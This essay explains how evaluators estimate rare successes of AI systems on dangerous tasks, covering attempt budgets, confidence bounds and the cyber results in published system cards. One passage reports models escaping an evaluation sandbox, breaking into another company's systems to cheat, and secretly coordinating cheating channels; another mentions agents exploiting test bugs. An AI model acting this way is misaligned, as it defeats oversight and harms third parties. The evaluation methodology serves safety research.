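If an attacker's probability of success per attempt (p) is 0.02, the probability of detection after each failure (d) must be about 0.02 or lower for the attacker to have at least an even chance of succeeding before being detected. Detection makes much less difference when p is 0.5. When the target is likely to notice failures, the mean success rate is therefore a better guide to danger than pass@k with a large k.

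Detection matters less to an attacker who will accept any target. With a p of 0.02 and a d of 0.1, a campaign against one target lasts 8.5 attempts on average, and about one campaign in six succeeds. An attacker who moves on whenever a target shuts them out still needs 50 attempts on average, spread over about six targets, and may have thousands more to choose from. This calculation assumes that p is similar for every target and that being caught by one target doesn't warn the others or lead to an arrest.

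Even attackers who are never detected can carry out only a limited number of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates this limit for a ten-person criminal group that attacks small and medium-sized businesses. It assumes that half of the attacks fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days, rounded up to five, so six members working on attacks could manage six a week. The paper lowers this to three a week, or about 150 a year, on the grounds that six would be too many for such a small group to organise.

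If p were 0.02 for each attack, a group making 150 attempts a year would have a 95% chance of at least one success and would average three successes a year. The figure of 150 is an assumption based on how much people can do in a week, not a count of real attacks. AI agents that carried out most of each attack could raise it considerably.

Attackers can often avoid detection by searching for a working exploit offline. Heelan contrasts writing an exploit, where an agent can fail on its own copy of the software as often as its budget allows, with moving through someone else's network, where one wrong action can end the operation. A real intrusion may involve both. Suppose that each offline attempt to write an exploit has a 2% chance of success, and that a finished exploit has a 50% chance of working the one time it is used on the target. An evaluator who tested the whole operation in single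 runs would measure a success rate of 1%. An attacker who made up to 200 attempts offline before touching the target would succeed about 49% of the time.

### Laboratory work

Physical work can limit the number of attempts more than money does. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, but only within 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

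The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 40.4% would succeed with language models and 18.8% without.

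The 5.2% is the share of people who succeeded within eight weeks, with as many attempts as they could fit in, so it already includes retries and is not a per-attempt p. A novice could fit about six such periods into a year. If each gave an independent 5.2% chance, the chance of success within the year would be about 27%. But someone who had already spent eight weeks in a laboratory would probably do better the next time. By comparison, six runs of Irregular's cryptography challenge would cost $23.

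Language models may also reduce the number of attempts that a laboratory task takes. In one of the five tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with language models succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of attempts for the other tasks.

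The trial probably understates the danger in some ways and overstates it in others. Its models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a novice working alone would have to obtain before making a first attempt.

An expert laboratory can make many more attempts at a single step. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a study in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This success rate is also about 5%, but the researchers made enough attempts to expect many successes. An evaluator who assumed that such a laboratory could make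 only as many attempts as the novices did would badly underestimate what it could do.

### Losing access to the model

An actor who uses a model through its developer's servers can lose access if the developer notices suspicious requests. Losing access ends the campaign, just as detection by the target does. If each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b, independently of whether the target notices, the campaign continues after a failure with probability (1 − d)(1 − b). When p is 0.02, d is 0.1 and b is 0.05, the possibility of a ban lowers the chance of eventual success from 17% to 12%.

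These numbers are only an illustration. The real effect depends on how easily a banned actor can open another account or switch to another model. A developer also can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But it can restrict access from the start. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners and open-source developers, so no one else could make any attempts with that model. By May, Anthropic expected models with similar cybersecurity skills to become more widely available soon, which would make this protection temporary.

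### Retrying single steps

Most serious tasks have several steps, and an actor who can save progress doesn't have to start again after every failure. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an independent 0.7 chance of success. A full run succeeds with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, and 20 full runs give a 44% chance of at least one success. An actor who saves progress and has up to three tries at each step has a 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, chance of passing each step and a 76% chance of passing all ten.

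Retrying failed steps also takes much less work than restarting the whole task. A run that stops at its first failure takes about 3.2 steps on average, so 20 runs take about 65. A run with up to three tries per step takes no more than 14 on average, counting retries. If the actor keeps going until the whole task succeeds, restarting takes 115 steps on average and retrying takes about 14.

An evaluation that reports only complete, unaided runs would give this system a p of 0.028. That figure is accurate for someone who starts the system and leaves it alone, but a person who watches it work, saves its progress and repeats failed steps could succeed far more often. The evaluator can estimate the difference by also measuring success at each step from a correct starting point.

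To retry a step, the actor must notice that it failed. In a laboratory, a mistake in an early step may become visible only several steps later, when the actor no longer knows which step to repeat. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were allowed to repeat individual tasks, and about 19 in 20 still didn't complete the core sequence.

Detection reduces the advantage of retrying single steps over restarting, but doesn't remove it. If each failed step has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, an actor who restarts after each failure eventually succeeds 23% of the time, while an actor who retries single steps succeeds 66% of the time. The actor who retries steps fails fewer times before succeeding, so there are fewer chances of being caught.

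### Attempts that nobody intends

An AI system can also do something dangerous while working on an ordinary task, even when nobody intends harm. The relevant k is then the number of ordinary runs by its developer and users. If a behaviour occurs in one run in 10,000, the probability that it appears at least once in 30,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. A test of 100 runs would have a 1% chance of revealing it.

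Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that one kind of task in 10,000 always triggers the behaviour, and that the 30,000 runs consist of 300 runs on each of 100 kinds of task. The average number of incidents is still three, but there is about a 99% chance of seeing none and about a 1% chance of seeing at least 300.

OpenAI disclosed an incident of this general kind in July 2026. According to CSIS, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat. Weeks earlier, according to one timeline, models in training had received accidentally impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, but agents recreated the communication channel within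 days.

CSIS's account doesn't give a rate per run, so the incident can't confirm any estimate of how rare such behaviour is. But it shows why multiplying a small p by a large number of runs can understate the danger. When agents can communicate, a method one agent finds can spread to others, so later attempts no longer have the same p as the first.

### Attempt budgets for four kinds of task

An evaluator who has no better information can start with an order-of-magnitude estimate of k, since a factor of two seldom changes the conclusion but a factor of 100 often does. With ten attempts, an actor has an even chance of succeeding at least once if p is about 7%. With 100 attempts, the same chance requires a p of only about 0.7%, and with 1,000, about 0.07%.

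In the table, a laboratory attempt is a novice's eight-week effort at the whole workflow, and a persuasion attempt is one message to one person. A system can make a huge number of persuasion attempts by writing to different people, but far fewer on a particular person, who is unlikely to keep reading after the first few messages. CSIS adds that AI can produce propaganda at scale but that real political influence also requires an audience. The figures for persuasion and for a single watched network are judgements, as are the cost, feedback and detection entries without a source.

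| Kind of task | Cost of an attempt | Feedback | Detection | Order of magnitude for k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline code analysis | Under $20 a run on average in Carlini and colleagues' OpenBSD search | Often automatic and fast | The target sees nothing, but the model's provider might | 1,000, as in the same search |
| Live intrusion, many possible targets | About five days of work in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Usually quick | May close off one target at a time | 100 a year; the same analysis assumes 150 |
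| Live intrusion, one watched target | Days of work or more | Usually quick | One failure may end the campaign | 10 (judgement) |
| Laboratory work by a novice | Eight weeks, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, plus materials | Often slow, and causes of failure may be unclear | Suppliers may notice unusual orders | 10 a year (judgement, based on the trial's length) |
| Persuasion of one particular person | Very low | A reply, or silence | The person may become suspicious | 10 (judgement) |
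| Persuasion of anyone in a large audience | Very low per message | Clear for payments, unclear for changed opinions | Platforms may close accounts | 10,000 or more (judgement) |

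## Estimating rare successes from a limited number of runs

An actor may be able to make 100 or 1,000 attempts at a task, but many evaluators stop after five or ten. When every run fails, the usual estimate of pass@k is zero, which can be badly wrong. In 16 runs of a severe task from the ten-task example, System B, whose p is 0.02, has a 72% chance of never succeeding. Its results would then look the same as those of System A, which can't do the task.

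### Bounds after zero successes

The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who sees n failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this result less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Putting it into the formula for pass@k gives the 95% upper bound

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Runs, all failures (n) | Bound on p | Bound on pass@10 | Bound on pass@50 | Bound on pass@200 |
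|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 85% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.0% | 14% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |

If a model fails all 16 of its runs, we can conclude almost nothing about whether an actor with 50 attempts would succeed. Even after 300 failures with no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on that actor's chance of success is 39%. Getting the bound below 5% takes about 58 failures for every attempt in the actor's budget, because ln 0.05/ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4. For a budget of 1,000 attempts, that means about 58,400 runs, which would cost over $220,000 at the $3.81 a run that Irregular paid for its cryptography challenge.

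A system with a p of zero would produce the same 300 failures, so a bound of 39% doesn't mean that 39% is likely. The bound also covers only one task. To have 95% confidence that the bounds for ten tasks all hold, an evaluator can replace 0.05 with 0.005 for each task, which raises the 39% to 59%.

One success in 300 runs would raise the upper bound on pass@50 from 39% to 55%, and the 95% lower bound from zero to 0.9%. If the success is real, the evaluator would know that the task is possible, but not whether an actor with 50 attempts would probably succeed.

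### Using the other tasks in the set

Kazdan and colleagues use results from a whole test set to forecast pass@k for a k far larger than the number of runs per task. Researchers had usually made such forecasts by regression. They estimated pass@k for every k up to the number of runs, fitted a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic scales, and extended it.

Kazdan and colleagues give several reasons why fitting an ordinary regression to the pass@k curve goes wrong. The points on the curve aren't independent, because they all come from the same runs. For a single task, a smooth curve of 50 points contains no more information than the number of successes. The points also differ in precision, but ordinary regression treats them as equally reliable. With 50 runs and a success probability of 0.02 per run, the standard error is 0.02 for pass@1 and 0.48 for pass@50.

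Some test sets don't follow a power law, and others follow one only at large k. Suppose the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.02/k^0.2. The first term is larger for about the first 100 attempts, and the second is larger after that. A power law fitted to the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.12% of tasks will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true share is 0.58%.

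Kazdan and colleagues write their regression equation with pass@k itself as a power of k, and an increasing power of k eventually exceeds 1. They do report regression forecasts above 1, which they lower to 1. But the power law described earlier applies to the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is close to the unsolved share when that share is small. A power law fitted to either quantity could never predict a pass rate above 1. If they ran the regression as written, their comparison may make regression look worse than it would in its usual form.

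Their own method models the tasks instead of the curve. It assumes that p follows a beta distribution across tasks, with the two parameters a and b introduced earlier. The chance of s successes in n runs of a randomly chosen task is then

C(n, s) × B(s + a, n − s + b)/B(a, b),

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). Statisticians call this the beta-binomial distribution. Kazdan and colleagues multiply these chances over all the tasks and choose the a and b that make the product largest. The forecast is

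pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b).

Schaeffer and colleagues had instead sorted the observed success rates into bins and fitted a beta distribution to them. Milletarì and Kundu point out that observed rates combine real differences between tasks with noise, so tasks with the same p can have different observed rates after a few runs. Tasks with no successes are the hardest case, because their observed rate is zero. Fitting the counts directly avoids this difficulty, because it treats zero successes in 16 runs as evidence that p is small and zero successes in 1,000 runs as much stronger evidence.

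Results from the other tasks can considerably change the estimate for a failed task. If the fit gives a = b = 0.25, which describes a test set where most tasks are either very easy or very hard, a task with 16 failures and no successes has an estimated 30% chance of success within 50 attempts. The upper bound from that task alone was 99.99%. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption that this task belongs to the same population as the others, which may not hold for a severe task that differs from the rest of the set.

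### Spending more runs on hard tasks

A forecast at large k depends mostly on the tasks with the smallest p. Learning whether a task has a p of 0.25 or 0.75 hardly helps, because a system will almost certainly solve either within 100 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues therefore always run the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. After a success, a task gets no more runs until every other task has at least as many successes.

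They support this rule with a calculation for a simpler estimator, which puts each task's observed success rate into the pass@k formula. An evaluator who knew every p in advance would get the most precise result by giving each task a number of runs proportional to √(p(1 − p)²ᵏ⁻¹). This expression is largest when p = 1/(2k). For k = 100, a task with p = 0.005 should get almost 5,000 times as many runs as one with p = 0.1.

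The benefit is clearest when a few tasks are hard and many are easy. If nearly all the tasks are hard, the rule spreads the runs almost evenly anyway. Kazdan and colleagues say the datasets they used make it difficult to isolate the effect of the sampling rule. In a simulation with 64 tasks, 256 runs in total and k = 1,000, the rule cut the mean squared error of the beta-binomial forecast from 0.000017 to 0.000006, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

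Switching to the beta-binomial fit made a bigger difference. In the same simulation, with runs spread evenly, the typical error was about 17 percentage points for the older binned method and 0.4 for the beta-binomial. The test favoured the beta-binomial, because the simulated p values were uniform between 0 and 1, and the uniform distribution is a beta distribution.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the methods on real data, using existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems covered programming, mathematics and harmful requests that a model should refuse. In the main comparison, each method was given 10,000 attempts in total, roughly 50 to 100 per problem, and had to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'.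 The binned method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

Even with unlimited runs, the forecast can be wrong if the true distribution of p doesn't have a beta shape. The test also can't check probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, and Kazdan and colleagues note that AI developers need forecasts for a k several orders of magnitude larger than theirs.

### What a fixed number of runs can't settle

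*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows why any forecast beyond the number of runs requires an assumption about the distribution of p, the chance that a run succeeds on a given task. The probability of getting any particular number of successes in n runs is a polynomial in p of degree n, so the counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ over the tasks. Pass@k depends on the averages up to pᵏ. When k is larger than n, two test sets can in general have the same distribution of counts but different values of pass@k, and adding more tasks doesn't help distinguish them.

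The even and split sets are the simplest example. One run per task can't distinguish them, although their pass@10 differs. A second run per task would distinguish them, but other pairs of sets would still look identical.

Singh and Singh measured the size of the problem with the 10,000-attempt records from *Large Language Monkeys*. The table shows the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The third column gives every value consistent with 16 runs per problem. It assumes an unlimited supply of similar problems, so it excludes ordinary sampling error. For the last two columns, Singh and Singh smoothed the data by adding half a success and half a failure to each problem's record, then fitted the beta-binomial to the results expected from 64 runs per problem.

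| Problems and model | Observed rates | Range allowed by 16 runs | Smoothed rates | Beta-binomial, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 68.1% | 72.3% |

More runs per problem can narrow the range a great deal. With 64 runs, the range for Llama 3 8B on MATH is only 6.6% to 6.8%. The beta-binomial forecast of 8.7% falls outside that range, so in this case the assumption about the distribution's shape caused more error than the shortage of runs. On both sets of MATH results and on CodeContests, the beta-binomial model predicted too many unsolved problems and so understated pass@1,000 by one to four percentage points.

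A fitted beta curve understated the share of GSM8K maths problems left unsolved after 1,000 attempts by a factor of more than 85. One of the 127 problems was solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, while all the others have success rates above 20%. That one problem has a 27% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which averages out to 0.21% over the whole set. A smooth beta curve that fits the 126 easier problems assigns almost no probability to a success rate that low. A dangerous-capability test with many ordinary tasks and one or two severe ones could easily have the same distribution of success rates.

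The observed and smoothed rates on CodeContests differ for another reason. Llama 3 70B never solved 87 of the 140 problems in 10,000 attempts. Treating them all as impossible leaves 71.3% of the set unsolved, while allowing each a tiny chance of success lowers this to 68.1%. The data are not enough to determine which assumption is correct.

Singh and Singh also give an interval that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose the evaluator is 95% confident that the share of similar tasks with no success in n runs is between L and U. The share still unsolved after k attempts is then between L^(k/n) and U. In simulations based on Llama 3 8B's MATH results, 16 runs per problem typically gave a range from almost zero to 42% for k = 1,000. For a single task with no success in n runs, the one-sided version of this interval gives 0.05^(k/n) as the smallest plausible chance that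 the task remains unsolved after k attempts, the same as the zero-success bound.

### Forecasting the riskiest queries

A deployed model faces more and more different queries as well as repeated ones, and the worst query among a million is likely to be worse than the worst among a thousand. Jones and colleagues forecast this growth from a small test. They call the chance that a fixed query draws a harmful output the query's elicitation probability. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers every query once:

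1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With enough queries, the aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed.

To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. For the aggregate risk, they use the measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the forecast for rarer ones.

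Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.001 and the highest is 0.01. The highest is ten times rarer than the tenth-highest, and its −ln p, where p is the elicitation probability, is a third lower (4.6 instead of 6.9). If −ln p falls by another third each time queries become ten times rarer, the highest probability will be about 0.046 among 10,000 queries and 0.13 among 100,000.

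Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the target behaviour was producing one particular harmful sentence. They calculated the probability of that sentence for each query from the tested model's token probabilities, without sampling any answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

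Across all the models and test sizes tried, 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. So the method usually works fairly well but is sometimes off by a factor of thousands.

The comparison method assumes the scores of all queries follow a normal distribution, which makes the negative log of p log-normal. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the worst-query risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake because a developer may release a model because of it. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries had average errors of 1.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude.

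The line depends on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can tilt it. A small test may also never reach the part of the distribution where the straight-line pattern holds. In forecasts for 10,000 queries, the average error was a factor of about 140 with 100 test queries and about 19 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the test. This assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model's answers or users find new applications for the model.

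A more realistic experiment sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful information. When no test query succeeded more than half the time but some later query did, the forecast gave the correct warning 75% of the time. The experiment covered 10,000 queries, so each substance could require a million answers. That is feasible for short replies, but hardly for agent runs that cost several dollars each and last for hours.

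### Breaking a task into stages

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method that needs fewer runs to estimate an agent's small probability of success. If no complete run succeeds, the evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. The agent tries each milestone several times, starting from a state where all the earlier ones are complete. The evaluator then multiplies the milestones' success rates to estimate the agent's probability of completing the whole task.

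Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a 1-in-20 chance of success, so that a full run succeeds on average once in 400 tries. A hundred full runs have a 78% chance of producing no successes, and about 95 of them will fail at the first milestone without testing the second. Testing each milestone separately 100 times gives an estimate of the full-run success rate with about a tenth of the variance, and the chance that either milestone shows no successes is only 1%.

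In Phuong and colleagues' expert best-of-N method, a human expert helps when the agent can't reach a milestone. At each step, the agent generates N possible next actions. The expert goes through them in order, starting with the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, and picks the first that would make progress. Choosing the i-th action multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)), so the first action divides the estimate by 2, the second by 6 and the third by 12.

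Other researchers tested both methods later in 2024 on ten tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 tries at each milestone. The milestone estimates fitted well when a full run counted as successful only if it passed every milestone in order. They were too low when the researchers judged runs only by the final answer, as a real actor would. The true rate then fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on seven tasks, and on one task it was 79% when the estimate was 39%.

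The gap arises because agents often find routes the evaluator didn't plan for. They complete steps in a different order, skip one, or guess an intermediate result. The researchers concluded that milestones would underestimate success on most realistic tasks, which would make a safety test understate the danger. Milestones suit tasks with only one practical route, such as creating an account with a program that must first be installed.

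Expert best-of-N did much worse, estimating a 0.4% success rate on a task that the agent solved 96% of the time. Accepting even the agent's first choice at a step halves the estimate, so ten trivial steps reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. The same researchers suggested asking the expert what share of the N actions at each step would make progress, and multiplying those shares. This gave an estimate of 98% on the first task, but 24% on another that the agent solved 91% of the time.

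More recent methods also build up to a rare event gradually, but they don't need a person to define the stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) regularly moves the sampling budget towards partial outputs that look more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts multilevel splitting, the kind of staged sampling that RareTrap uses, to a model's internal activations. It reports that the best estimator depends on the cost of computing and on whether the evaluator would rather risk an overestimate or an underestimate.

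*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's activations to make harmful outputs more common, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the change. If the altered model produces a harmful output with probability 0.1 and the original produces it with probability 0.0001, that output counts as 0.001 of a success.

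All three methods require access to a model's internal activations, which outside testers usually don't have. They also estimate the probability of text outputs, not of success on tasks that take an agent hours. For those tasks, evaluators such as Irregular and Spence et al. have repeatedly run the full task.

### Grading errors over many attempts

All these estimates assume the grader is right, but false passes accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader passes 1% of failed attempts by mistake, independently each time, a system that can't do the task has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 100 attempts.

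As real successes become rarer, false ones make up a larger share of apparent successes. With a 1% false-pass rate, about a third of apparent successes are false when p is 0.02, and 91% are false when p is 0.001.

For the chance of any false pass within k attempts to stay below 5%, the grader's false-pass rate must be under about 0.05/k, or 0.05% for 100 attempts. Showing that the rate is this low is as hard as showing that a system rarely succeeds. The evaluator would have to give the grader about 58 × k known failures, or 5,800 for 100 attempts, and see it reject every one.

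Some grading errors don't accumulate over repeated runs. If 1% of tasks have a broken check that accepts anything, and the grader is perfect on the rest, false passes raise pass@100 by at most one percentage point. But a task with a broken check would pass on every rerun, so repeatability alone doesn't show that a success is real.

Graders can also reject real successes, which weakens the zero-success bound. Suppose a grader misses one real success in five. After 300 apparent failures, the 1.0% bound applies only to the chance of a success that the grader accepts. The bound on the true p is a quarter higher, which raises the bound on pass@50 from 39% to 46%.

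### Runs that reach a limit

Evaluators usually limit the tokens, steps or time for each run and count a run as failed if it reaches the limit. Singh and Singh note that changing a limit changes the p that the evaluation measures, just as changing the scorer does. A bound from these runs is therefore valid only for an actor with the same limits.

Suppose that none of 300 runs succeeds and that 120 of them reach the token limit. The bound of 1.0% still holds at that limit. With a higher limit, any of the 120 might have succeeded, so the success rate could be around 40%. Reporting only "0 of 300" would hide this possibility. If only three runs had reached the limit, they could have raised the success rate by only about one percentage point.

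How close the successful runs came to the limit suggests how much the limit matters. In Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost far less on average than failed ones, so most successes came long before the limit, and a higher limit would probably add few more. If successes tend to finish just under the limit, many of the runs that reached it may also have been close to succeeding. If no run succeeded, the evaluator can continue some of the stopped runs or repeat part of the test with a limit several times higher.

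### Reading transcripts

An evaluator who sees one surprising success might rerun the task to find out whether it was a fluke. If successes are rare, this takes many runs. When the true probability of success is 0.01 per run, there is an 82% chance that 20 further runs will contain no success, and the evaluator needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another.

Reading the transcript, the record of what the agent did, takes far fewer resources than rerunning the task. With a 1% false-pass rate, 100 failed attempts produce only one false success on average, so a person can check every apparent success to see whether the agent completed the task, exploited a bug in the test environment, or found an answer left there by accident. The seven highest scores in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study came from runs that had used forbidden data, which no number of reruns would have revealed.

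A transcript also shows how much luck was involved. If the agent guessed a password correctly, the success may never recur. If it chose an unusual first step and then followed a sound plan, the evaluator can start new runs from just after that step. A 50% success rate from there would mean that the first step is the main obstacle, and an actor who knows that step could expect a p far above 0.01.

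Reading only the successes would bias the results downwards, because reviewers would remove false passes but never find false failures. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of failures. Some may be refusals, tool crashes or runs that reached a limit just short of the goal. Others may be successes that the grader wasn't designed to detect, like the run in which o3 reported a Linux vulnerability that Heelan hadn't known about.

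## How published evaluations summarise dangerous capabilities

Published evaluations rarely show readers every run. The developer or outside tester chooses how to summarise the results, and one document may use several summaries. For example, the cybersecurity section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published in April 2026 alongside the model, scores one test by pass@12, another by pass@1, and a third by whether the model ever succeeded.

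### Three scoring rules in one system card

The pass@12 scores come from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran each professional-level challenge 16 times and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (runs), which is ambiguous. If OpenAI used the unbiased estimator, one success in 16 runs gives a score of 0.75. If it picked the best 12 runs, one success gives a score of 1, and the overall result is the share of challenges solved at least once in 16 runs. For a challenge with a p of 1/16, the first method averages 0.54 and the second 0.64. The difference hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which had saturated the test. OpenAI therefore didn't run it on GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that does more computing in parallel.

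CVE-Bench tests whether models can find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, without giving the model the source code or a description of the vulnerability, and reported pass@1. It wanted to know how consistently the model could find these vulnerabilities because its experts considered them relatively straightforward. OpenAI says consistency matters because it affects the cost of finding vulnerabilities, and because a model that needs few attempts may evade defences that detect large-scale attempts.

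Pass@1 is an imperfect measure of consistency, though. If a model has a pass@1 of 67%, its pass-all-3, the share of challenges it solves in all three attempts, could be 67% if it always solves the same challenges, or 30% if it has an independent two-in-three chance of solving each challenge on every attempt. OpenAI could calculate pass-all-3 from the same 102 runs.

OpenAI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to plan an attack and carry out several steps in sequence. The evaluation has 15 scenarios with 16 trials each, and a model passes a scenario if at least one trial succeeds. GPT-5.5 passed 14 scenarios, GPT-5.4 Thinking 11 and GPT-5.3-Codex 12.

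OpenAI's point about detection applies at least as strongly to these ranges as to CVE-Bench, because a real intruder can rarely attack the same network 16 times unnoticed. One scenario temporarily locks the agent out if it sets off too many defences at once. Success in at least one of 16 trials is a reasonable test of whether the model can do the task at all, but it is weak evidence about whether an attack on a monitored network would work.

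### A scenario that went from pass to fail and back

In the Firewall Evasion scenario, the agent has to obtain privileged credentials and use them to change a network's policy. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 passed, but GPT-5.4 Thinking failed. The table shows how likely a model is to pass under OpenAI's rule.

| True p | Chance of a pass in 16 trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 5% | 56% |
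| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 97% |

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would pass the task only slightly more often than it fails. If all three models had that success rate, the chance of this exact sequence of pass, fail and pass would be about 14%. GPT-5.4 Thinking may therefore be no worse at the task than GPT-5.3-Codex, even though failing it is the only reason its combined pass rate is lower (73.3% compared with 80%).

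OpenAI discards most of the information in the 16 results by reporting only a pass or a fail. With 95% confidence, a pass is compatible with any per-trial success rate above 0.3%, and a fail with any rate below 17%. GPT-5.4 Thinking had no successes. Its difference from GPT-5.3-Codex would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in at least five trials.

The evidence that GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 Thinking is stronger. GPT-5.5 passed three scenarios that the older model had failed, and it failed none that the older model had passed. If both models had the same p on a scenario, the chance that the older one would fail and the newer one pass would be at most 1 in 4, and the chance of this happening on all three would be at most 1 in 64. OpenAI attributes the higher pass rate to GPT-5.5's persistence, which is plausible but hard to check without knowing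 how many trials succeeded.

### AISI's expert tasks

The card also includes results from outside testers. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 had the second-highest pass@1 of any model, at 66.7% ± 15.9%, and the highest pass@5, at 90.5% ± 12.9%. GPT-5.4 had a pass@1 of 52.4% ± 19.2% and a pass@5 of 71.4% ± 19.8%.

The percentages are consistent with 21 tasks run five times each, and the margins for pass@5 match 95% intervals calculated from 21 tasks. GPT-5.5 would then have solved 19 tasks at least once and GPT-5.4 would have solved 15. Even if GPT-5.5 solved every task that GPT-5.4 did, only four tasks would separate the models. If two equally good models differed on four tasks, one of them would solve all four one time in eight.

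GPT-5.5's ranking by average success rate also changed between reports. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, ahead of the 66.7% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's card. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later AISI figures of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. If there were 105 attempts each time, GPT-5.5 gained five successes and Mythos Preview lost about five, which was enough to reverse their order. All four figures are well within each other's margins of error. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its narrow cyber tasks, but with a lead within the margin of error.

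### Irregular's scenarios

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a long attack from beginning to end and recover from failures along the way. According to OpenAI's card, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 26% across all 11. GPT-5.4 solved 5, with an average of 9%. The number solved rose by 40%, while the average almost tripled. Much of the improvement therefore came from succeeding more often on the challenges each model solved at least once, where the average success rate rose from about 20% to 41%.

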